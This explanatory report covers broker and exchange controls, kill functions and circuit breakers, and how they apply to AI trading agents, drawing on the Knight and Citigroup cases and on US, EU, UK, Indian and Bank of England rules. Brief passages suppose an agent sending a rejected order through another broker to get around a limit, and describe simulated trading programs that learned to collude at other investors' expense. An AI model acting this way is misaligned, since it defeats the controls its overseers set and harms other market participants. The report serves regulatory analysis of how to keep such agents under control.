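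The limits apply to orders when they are entered, whether or not they later execute. Some firms asked the SEC to count only completed trades, but a fast algorithm could build up a huge exposure before its trades were counted. A broker may use models to discount orders that are unlikely to execute. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), it may not let a bad order through and then try to cancel it, because the exchange might execute the order first. These answers are the views of SEC staff and do not have the force of a rule.

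The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can use software from an exchange or a vendor, provided the supplier is independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled them would be policing itself. The one exception is for a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end investor better. The first broker can hand over some compliance checks to that customer by written contract, but the first broker keeps the financial limits and remains responsible for the whole system.

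Each year the broker has to review how well the controls work, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's experience suggests this is a weak safeguard. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and Knight fixed that one system without checking whether others could send bad orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the certificate without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

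Knight also checked orders too early. Several systems screened orders before they reached SMARS, but few checks applied to the orders SMARS sent out. The SEC held that the rule required a control immediately before orders left for the market. By the same logic, an AI agent's limits need to be enforced outside its own software.

Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty, a censure and a review by an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

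### Cutting off software the broker does not run

Knight's faulty software was its own, but the rule works the same way when the software belongs to a client. Suppose a small investment fund has an AI agent that trades shares through a broker, and the broker gives the fund a credit limit of $1 million. A forged news story convinces the agent that a company is about to receive a takeover bid, and the agent sends a $50,000 buy order every second. If the broker counts the full value of each order against the limit, it accepts the first 20 and rejects the rest. The broker can do this without seeing the story, knowing which model the agent uses or having any connection to the fund's computers.

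The broker's staff can go beyond the automatic limit and suspend the agent's trading at that broker, either by lowering the fund's limit to zero during the day or by withdrawing approval from the login the agent uses. Orders that the exchange accepted earlier may still be waiting there. A kill function would cancel them, but the rule's text does not require the broker to do so.

The broker therefore has the authority to suspend this channel, and the rule requires it to do so in the cases covered by the preset numerical limits. The broker also decides when to end the suspension. SEC staff allow it to raise a limit that has blocked orders if the circumstances justify this and it records the reasons. The rule gives the client no right to a hearing and sets no deadline for a decision, so a fund that disagrees has to rely on its contract or move to another broker.

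However, the broker usually sees only orders and trades, just as the furniture maker's bank sees payments but not invoices. An agent that follows bad information at a modest pace therefore looks like a customer with poor judgement. Surveillance staff get trade reports at once, but the SEC does not require them to search for manipulation immediately, so an agent could trade for some time before anyone questioned the pattern. The broker sees even less when its client is another broker, because it may see only the combined trading of all that client's customers in one account. To stop a single faulty agent, it would have to either ask the client to act or block all of the client's customers.

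Retail brokers that invite customers to connect an agent may see more. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*, a comparison of five trading platforms' disclosures. Customers can also disconnect the agent themselves. Yet Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not control, supervise or audit connected agents, and that customers bear all the risk of the agents' trades. This is compatible with the market access rule, because a broker with market access can control which orders reach the market without controlling the software that generates them. But it must still reject an agent's orders when they break the limits, even if it has disclaimed responsibility for the agent.

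### Where the rule stops helping

If the fund's agent has accounts at three brokers, each with a $1 million limit, it can place $3 million of mistaken orders without any broker breaking the rule. The SEC did address a similar problem within a single broker. A firm that gives a customer access to five exchanges can split a $1 million limit into five limits of $200,000, so that the total holds even if the exchanges' systems do not communicate. The rule has no equivalent for a customer who uses several brokers. SEC staff expect a broker to consider a customer's activity in all markets when it sets the limit, but the broker then counts only the orders that go through it.

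An agent that chooses its own steps could make this worse. If the first broker rejects an order, the agent might work around the rejection by sending the order through the second, even though nobody programmed it to. Stopping only one account can also break a hedge whose two halves are at different brokers, and only the fund can see both halves.

The rule has other gaps that matter for agents.

| What the agent does | How far the rule reaches |
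|---|---|
| Trades futures, or options on futures | The rule does not apply, except to futures on securities traded through ordinary brokers |
| Sends share orders that its broker passes to a market maker off the exchange | The broker need not count them towards the credit limit |
| Trades through a small broker that reaches exchanges only through a larger one | The larger broker has to limit the small broker as a whole, not each of its customers |
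| Loses its owner's money slowly, in ordinary-looking trades | No limit is likely to trigger |

The second and fourth rows are the most serious for retail customers. US retail brokers often send orders to market makers instead of exchanges. The credit limits exist to protect the broker and the market, not the customer. If a customer puts $5,000 into a separate account for an agent and the agent loses it all, the broker may never have been at risk. The checks for mistaken prices and sizes would catch some errors, but not a long run of bad decisions.

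In February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it held, which it valued at about $250,000. Finder notes that no brokerage account was involved. A size limit like the one brokers apply to share orders might have stopped the transfer, but the market access rule covers only orders for securities.

It is also unclear how the requirement to approve users applies to agents. The SEC expected brokers to vet the people who use their trading systems and to verify their identity. If a customer passes these checks and then gives the login to an agent, the broker has approved the account but knows nothing about the agent trading in it. The agent's operator could also replace the model without the broker noticing. The rule does not require agents to have their own credentials.

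### What US regulators have told firms about agents

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has given the most detailed advice. Its *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes "trade execution agents", which analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying degrees of human oversight.

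Lawyers and FINRA describe the effect of this advice differently. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's duties shift once an AI system can act as well as produce text. But FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) carries a notice that it creates no new legal requirements and relieves firms of no existing ones. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, made the same point in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. The two views differ less than they seem to, because brokers already need a supervisory system suited to their business, and one adequate for software that summarises documents would hardly be adequate for an agent that trades. No FINRA document cited here specifies when a broker must suspend an agent.

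The SEC has said less about agents. Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told a meeting on AI in March 2026 that the agency's mandate is technology-neutral, but his remarks concerned AI in general. In June 2026 the SEC proposed changes to the market access rule, but they would not fill the gaps for agents. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes them as conforming edits that follow from a plan to abolish a separate rule on how brokers route orders between exchanges.

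Another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the commission's chairman, Michael Selig, promised an approach mindful of the risks and asked the industry how to deal with AI in derivatives markets. His request for input is not a proposed rule.

Robinhood opened share trading to customers' agents on 27 May 2026, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. On 23 June, seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses someone else's agent, whether the SEC requires safeguards such as position limits and transaction logs, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC's existing powers are enough or Congress needs to legislate.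 They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

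## Kill functions in European, British and Indian trading rules

Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once, and exchanges to be able to shut a firm out. Britain kept both duties after leaving the EU. The US market access rule, by contrast, stops bad orders before they leave the broker but does not require anyone to cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. India's rules for retail customers go further than the EU's in one respect, because they let an exchange stop a single algorithm while the broker's other business continues.

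Like the US rule, these rules cover many AI agents without mentioning them. EU and British law define trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as whether and when to place an order, or its price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. An agent that only suggests trades to a person would usually fall outside the definition.

### The firm's own kill function

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, sets out the general duty. As worded in Better Regulation, a legal database, it requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have controls that keep its trading within suitable limits, prevent erroneous orders and avoid contributing to a disorderly market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) gives the details. Its Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted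 orders" at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to, including the orders of clients who trade through the firm. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the article as applicable, with no known changes.

A firm can cancel one agent's orders and leave the rest alone only if it knows which orders belong to that agent. Article 12 therefore also requires it to be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible. *Emergency Controls*, a help page from the software vendor CQG, describes a screen built for this duty, where users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm. If a firm runs five agents under one algorithm number, it has to cancel the orders of all five to cancel one agent's orders.

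Article 12 covers only cancellation, so an agent may send new orders after its existing ones are cancelled. Other articles deal with blocking new orders. Under Article 15, a firm must count how many times a strategy has run, and after a preset number the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This rule covers a complete suspension, from trigger to restart. The firm must also set limits on price, order size and the number of messages, which block orders that exceed them before they are sent.

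The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control team that does not report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Regulators, venues and clearing firms must be able to reach the monitoring staff at any time, and the firm must periodically test the phone numbers and other contact channels. Compliance staff need either access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who has that access.

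A firm that rents its AI model from a developer must still meet all of these requirements. It remains fully responsible for software it buys from others and must know enough about that software to comply. Before a substantial update to an algorithm, the firm must test it again and get approval from someone designated by senior management. But a developer can change a model without the firm doing anything, and it is unclear whether that would count as an update by the firm.

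A broker that lets clients send orders under its own trading code has much the same control over limits and orders as a US broker. It must also be able to suspend a client when it is not satisfied that continued access would be consistent with its rules for fair and orderly trading. This trigger is wider than a credit limit, so a broker could use it against an agent that places suspicious orders at a modest pace and would probably stay within the US rule's numerical limits.

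### Who can ask an exchange to act

A second regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), applies to the trading venues. Its Article 18 is a working model of remote suspension by several authorised parties. A venue must be able to suspend a member firm's or a single trader's access, on its own initiative or at the request of any of four other parties. It must also be able to cancel waiting orders, but in a narrower set of cases.

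| Who | Suspending access | Cancelling waiting orders |
|---|---|---|
| The venue | On its own initiative | After a suspension it began, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates |
| The member firm | On request | On request, if it is technically unable to delete its own orders |
| A client with sponsored access, which sends orders straight to the venue under a member's code | Not listed | On request, if it is technically unable to delete its own orders |
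| The clearing member, which guarantees the member's trades | On request | Not listed |
| The central counterparty, which stands between buyer and seller | On request, if its own rules provide for this | Not listed |
| The national regulator | On request | After a suspension it began |

Each of these parties knows something different. The member may know that its agent has gone wrong but have lost its connection to the exchange. The clearing member may see losses that the member cannot cover, and would have to pay them itself. The regulator may have had a call from another exchange. None of them needs a link to the agent's software, because the venue stops the agent's orders.

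The lists do not quite match. If a clearing member requests a suspension, Article 18 does not clearly provide for cancelling the suspended firm's remaining orders, which could still be executed. A venue might treat any suspension it carries out as one it initiated and cancel the orders anyway, and its published rules should make clear whether it does.

Article 18 also contains few provisions for reviewing a suspension. Venues must publish their suspension and cancellation policies, and the cancellation policy must include a dispute procedure. Venues must also have set criteria for suspensions that penalise breaches of the membership conditions. But the article sets no maximum length for a suspension and no test for lifting one. It requires the venue to be able to act on a request but does not specify whether the venue must agree to it, though few exchanges would refuse their regulator.

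The smallest unit a venue must be able to suspend is a trader. If an agent sends orders under its own login, the venue may be able to cut off that login. If the agent shares a login with a human trader, cutting it off also removes the human's access.

### India's numbered algorithms

India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to retail customers, under its circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (4 February 2025). The exchange gives each algorithm an identifier, which every order from that algorithm must carry. The exchange must remain able to use a kill switch on the orders from one identifier. SEBI describes this switch as the last line of defence against a malfunction and expects it to work automatically when preset conditions are met.

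In Europe, the firm has to know which algorithm sent an order. In India, the exchange knows too, so it can stop a faulty program without waiting for the broker to find it and without cutting off the broker's other customers. If 3,000 customers of one broker use the same trading program, the exchange can stop it for all of them at once. The same program may have a different identifier at a second broker, so the exchange would have to find and stop both.

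The circular also assigns responsibility for each algorithm by treating the broker as the principal and the company that supplies the algorithm as its legal agent. SEBI does not regulate these suppliers directly, but they must be on an exchange's approved list. A customer's program can connect only with a key specific to that customer and supplier, and only from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved.

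SEBI twice postponed the rules, which were due to apply from August 2025 and then from October. In a September circular, SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready begin on 1 October and set a series of deadlines for the others. Brokers that missed these deadlines would be barred from signing up new customers for this kind of trading. The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, a date that Mint's *Sebi's algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* also gives. According to a National Stock Exchange circular, the exchange's system enforces part of the tagging by rejecting orders with certain invalid values in an identifier field.

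Parts of the framework fit AI agents badly. SEBI classes an algorithm as a "black box" if its logic is not open to users and repeatable. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly be a black box. Its supplier would have to register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changed. An agent that revises its strategy every morning could need daily registration, unless the exchange treats the agent's general instructions as the logic and the strategy as its output.

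The other problem is that registration depends on order speed. *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August* (Tiwari, 2025) reports that customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send more than ten orders a second. That threshold suits high-speed trading, but an agent that reads the news and places an order every few minutes would fall far below it and could still empty its owner's account. Without a registration, the exchange may have no identifier specific to that agent and would have to stop the customer instead.

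Some brokers appear to have applied this category too broadly. According to Tiwari, in *Street signs*, the exchange has warned them against classing ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" to give them fixed-address access meant for people who program their own algorithms. Brokers must now get a signed undertaking from such customers, who also give up recourse to the exchange's grievance process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get one faces a penalty of ₹5,000 per customer, up to ₹100,000. It reaches that cap at twenty customers, so the penalty is unlikely to worry a large broker.

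### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

An order entered on 2 May 2022 severely tested the European controls. A trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators later fined the firm: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large banks and investment firms. Most of what follows comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

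The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, but a price feed was down, so the system valued each one at minus one. The only total the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box showed that the remaining orders came to about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Because a person approved this order twice, the case is a reason to doubt human approval as the main safeguard on an agent.

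| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| The order-entry system blocked some orders outright | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused others | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended others after they had begun trading | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

In just under 14 minutes, from 08:56:40 to 09:10:30, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close.

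Automatic controls stopped $418 billion of the $444 billion. The execution algorithm also helped because it was designed to release the sale gradually over the whole day. An agent with the same faulty instruction and no such schedule could have done far more damage in 14 minutes.

The people monitoring the orders did much worse. The team that normally did this was on leave. The desk covering for it did not escalate any of 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and spent part of the morning calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A second monitoring team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

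The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk, and took about three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel the order. At its average pace, Citigroup would have sold roughly another $350 million of shares in that time. An instant kill function would have prevented those sales, but not the ones made in the first ten minutes, before anyone at the firm knew about the mistake.

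Citigroup's London desk lacked a limit that no trader could override on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, later set at $4 billion. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the firm had also raised the share price move that suspends an order from 5% to 15%, and it had not reviewed the threshold since. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup tested its systems one by one and never tested how an order flowed through all of them. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by testing the model, the order gateway and the broker's limits only separately.

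Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks of the error, the firm had added the basket limit in London and put the price control back to 5%.

### What a stop leaves behind

Cancelling the basket did not reverse the sales Citigroup had already made. Article 18 requires venues to be able to cancel completed trades when their own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. It does not require this for a member's mistake, although a venue's own policy may cover some obvious errors.

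Stopping can also leave a firm with risks it meant to remove. Citigroup's basket was a hedge. A client wanted to sell index futures, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, and the trader was selling shares to offset part of that exposure. If the order had been the right size and someone had cancelled it halfway, the firm would still have had the client's trade with only half the intended protection.

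Suppose an agent buys €2 million of shares and is about to sell index futures of the same value to protect the firm against a general fall in the market. If the agent is suspended between the two trades, the firm holds €2 million of unprotected shares. A 3% fall then costs the firm €60,000, and the agent that would normally deal with the problem is off.

The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup in which this happened without a kill function. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over, because the monitoring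 system had not linked the two orders. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

Cancelling all of a firm's waiting orders can also remove ones that protect it, such as an instruction to sell a holding if the price drops below a set level. If the firm is a market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell, the cancellation leaves everyone else with fewer parties to trade with. This is a minor inconvenience in a calm market but could deepen a fall in prices.

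EU and British rules cover what happens to open orders and positions after a shutdown, but leave the method to the firm. Under Article 14 of the regulation for firms, a firm needs a policy for using its kill function and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions when an algorithm is off. It must be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and must test these arrangements every year. A safe state for a trading agent therefore usually requires a person who can trade by hand and knows why each position is there. If the agent's reasons exist only in its working notes, that person may be unable to tell a hedge from a bet.

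A suspension by the exchange makes closing positions harder. Article 18 has no exception for trades that only reduce a position, so a suspended firm may be unable to sell its holdings on the market where it bought them. It would need access to another venue or a broker willing to trade for it. A venue could write such an exception into its own rules, which would be worth doing for agents that hold large positions.

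### How well firms keep their controls

The FCA checked how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, comply with the British version of the regulation for firms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) notes that such firms account for much of the trading in the most active markets. A summary by the law firm Linklaters, *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, reports that most of the ten understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly.

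Some of the weaknesses directly affect suspension. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists outdated or incomplete documents, inconsistent records of testing, under-resourced surveillance, compliance staff with uneven technical knowledge, and confusion over who owned which control. A firm with unclear ownership may have a working kill function that nobody feels entitled to use. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved. Ten firms are a small sample, but their whole business is automated trading, so a fund manager that adds an agent to an ordinary trading desk is unlikely to have better records.

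Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* traces a 2024 exercise by EU regulators to the event that also led to the British fines, the sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 that accompanied Citigroup's error. The exercise examined the controls that firms apply before sending an order, and it led to a briefing in February 2026. In the briefing, ESMA (2026) set out what national regulators should expect on those controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, areas where their practice had diverged. It also distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones that a trader can override, the distinction that mattered most at Citigroup.

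ESMA also included AI in the briefing because algorithmic traders now use it widely. This places AI within the existing rules on algorithms, much as the FCA has done in Britain. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out, but a firm that ignored it would face questions from its regulator.

These rules work reasonably well for one AI agent at one firm, where there is an order to trace and someone to call. They work less well if agents at twenty firms read the same false report and sell the same shares, each within its limits. The price could then collapse even if every firm's controls were working properly. A venue that monitors the combined flow of orders might notice, but it would have no single member to suspend and would have to rely on a circuit breaker.

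## The Bank of England's idea of a market-wide stop

The Bank of England is exploring whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading when AI agents cause a crash. A market-wide stop would cover the case where agents at many firms sell at once, which one firm's kill function cannot cover. The Bank has not proposed a rule, and the research that might support one is still under way.

### What Breeden said

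Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea on 30 June 2026 in a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. She described joint research on how AI agents behave in markets and said it could explore some remedies. It could examine whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, and whether the goals firms give their agents could include public policy goals. It could also examine whether markets need guardrails, which she compared to "circuit breakers or kill switches", to restrict or halt all trading when faulty AI models set off a crash.

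She did not say what would trigger a stop, who would order it, or whether it would apply to everyone or only to agents. *Bank of England issues market meltdown warning over AI*, published by the Scottish chamber of commerce AGCC, went further than she did by reporting that she had "called for" a kill switch. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, is closer to her words.

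The Bank was already under pressure from MPs to show that it was acting. In January 2026, according to Computer Weekly, the Treasury Committee wrote that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the FCA exposed the public to potential serious harm. Breeden rejected that description in a letter the committee published in April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the letter described simulations focused on herding, where many investors make the same trade at the same time.

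The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, returned to the subject in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The article does not mention a market-wide stop. The summary of Breeden's September podcast interview in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026) does not mention one either, and refers more generally to oversight and systemic risk.

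The Bank has some reason to take its time, because only 2% of the firms that answered in full a survey it published with the FCA in October had given agents broad autonomy. Of the same firms, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. The figures cover every kind of financial work, so the shares for trading could be higher or lower.

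Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, has moved in the same direction as Breeden. In a 2024 speech, given in a personal capacity, he argued that every trading algorithm needs internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch, which each firm would have to provide, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. This doesn't contradict what he told MPs, because the later warning was about what agents could do.

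### How agents could sell together

Suppose twenty fund managers each hold £500 million of British bank shares, and each uses an agent built on the same AI model. A news story suggests that one bank has hidden losses. Within seconds, every agent reads it and decides to sell 5% of its holding, or £25 million. The market could easily absorb one such sale, and each decision might have been sensible if the other agents had not made it too, but the twenty sales total £500 million, more than buyers have ready. The price falls sharply, the agents take the fall as confirmation of the story, and they sell again.

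The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Market intelligence suggests that their selling contributed to a rise in French bond yields. AI agents could do the same thing faster. Their opinions might also vary less than people's, since about three quarters of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used models from one developer.

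Agents that run on the same model can still make different decisions, though. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market where language models traded through an order book, and found that they consistently followed the strategies he gave them. An agent told to buy cheap shares might therefore buy what a trend-following agent is selling, even if both run on the same model. The danger that agents will make the same trades is greater if most operators write similar instructions.

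Breeden spoke of faulty models, but the Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments even when each works as intended. In the example above, an investigator might find no fault in any of the twenty agents. A stop that required proof of a fault would come too late or not at all, so a workable trigger would probably have to depend on prices or the flow of orders.

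The collusion Hall worries about is a separate problem. The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits* describes simulations by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which trading programs learned, without communicating, to behave like a cartel at other investors' expense. Such collusion might never cause a sudden fall in prices, in which case a market-wide stop would do nothing about it.

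### What the simulations can tell

The research Breeden referred to is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project's poster adds two aims that matter for a stop, examining how agents amplify stress and exploring interventions that shape their behaviour.

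The project was still running in June 2026, and BIS had published no results from it. Its design also limits what it can show, because a portfolio manager decides how much of each asset to hold, whereas a crash can depend on what happens to orders within seconds. The project may show whether agents would sell at the same time, but not how far the price would fall or whether a five-minute pause would help.

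A finished experiment comes from Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, which the European Central Bank (ECB) published without adopting its views. It tested withdrawals from an investment fund, where a rush for the exit works much like a bank run. The full working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues' *Ex Machina*, gives the rules. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them choose whether to leave early or stay. Leaving pays 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so every departure hurts the investors who remain. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

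(50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody leaves, but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do. The tipping point is 20 departures. When θ is below 0.5, leaving is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is. In between, the best choice depends on what everyone else does.

Separate experiments used two kinds of AI to simulate the 30 investors. The first used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which action has earned the highest reward. Each investor trained for 500,000 rounds, and the experiment ran 25 times. The second used DeepSeek's R1, a language model. For each investor, a separate request gave the model a description of the game, and the model made one decision. This experiment ran three times.

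| Version of the game | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ, and the fund always pays | All leave below about 0.56 and all stay above it | All leave when θ is low, all stay when it is high, and they split in between |
| The fund may default and pay nothing | Nearly all leave, even when staying is clearly better | Almost no change |
| Each investor gets a slightly different private estimate of θ | Too many leave when the estimates are imprecise | Investors switch close to the point that economic theory predicts |

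The Q-learning investors rushed out because of how they learn. Each time one of them stays and the fund defaults, its estimate of the value of staying falls by 10%. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if the others stay, but five defaults in a row would cut the estimate to about 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance of five in a row is about one in 3,000, but training is long enough for it to happen. The investor then starts leaving, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never correct its estimate.

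These results only partly support the fear that agents on the same model will act alike. In the middle range, copies of one language model with identical instructions reached different decisions because they formed different beliefs about the other investors. The older technique produced the stampede. But when the language models received private estimates, which is closer to how real investors get information, they all reasoned the same way and used a common threshold. With precise estimates, the paper's formula puts that threshold at about 0.57. A small decline in the economy, from 0.59 to 0.55, would then take withdrawals from none to all with little warning.

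The experiment used only one language model and had no market price or news, and the language-model investors could not watch and react to one another. Anand and colleagues say circuit breakers may be needed to curb such excessive withdrawals, but they did not include one in the simulation. The evidence on whether circuit breakers work comes from real markets, and nearly all of it predates AI agents.

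### Three experiences with circuit breakers

The best case for a very short pause is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traces it to a large investor that began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its algorithm set the pace of selling by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and sped up the selling. By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the futures market had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

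At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's system detected that the next trades could set off a cascade, and it paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate, but it gave other traders' programs time to send new buy orders. A pause may therefore help even when programs do the trading.

The pause covered only the futures, so individual shares kept trading even though many buyers had withdrawn from them too. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. A stop for agents could have the same weakness if it covered one market but not the markets linked to it.

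The current US circuit breaker covers all share trading. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two lower thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market reached the 7% threshold four times.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
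|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The pauses did not end the decline, and on 12 and 16 March prices fell much further after trading resumed. But the fall never reached 13%, and trading reopened in an orderly way each time. The 15 minutes gave investors time to digest real news. AI agents can read the news in seconds, so a pause would mainly give their operators time to check what they were doing and suspend the faulty ones. If the operators did not intervene, the agents might go straight back to selling.

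China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Its new scheme stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the scheme, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening and 7% within about two minutes of reopening, so trading ended for the day before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

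The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. The US thresholds are at least six percentage points apart. A stop for AI agents would need a gap at least that wide, and probably wider if the agents act faster than people do.

### Do traders rush to sell as a limit nears?

China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being locked in sell early, pushing the price towards the limit. If the effect is strong, a circuit breaker makes a crash more likely.

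Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's theoretical paper *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed that traders who expect a halt may bring their trades forward, which can make prices more volatile. Similarly, in the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, a market-wide halt raises the probability that prices reach the threshold that triggers it.

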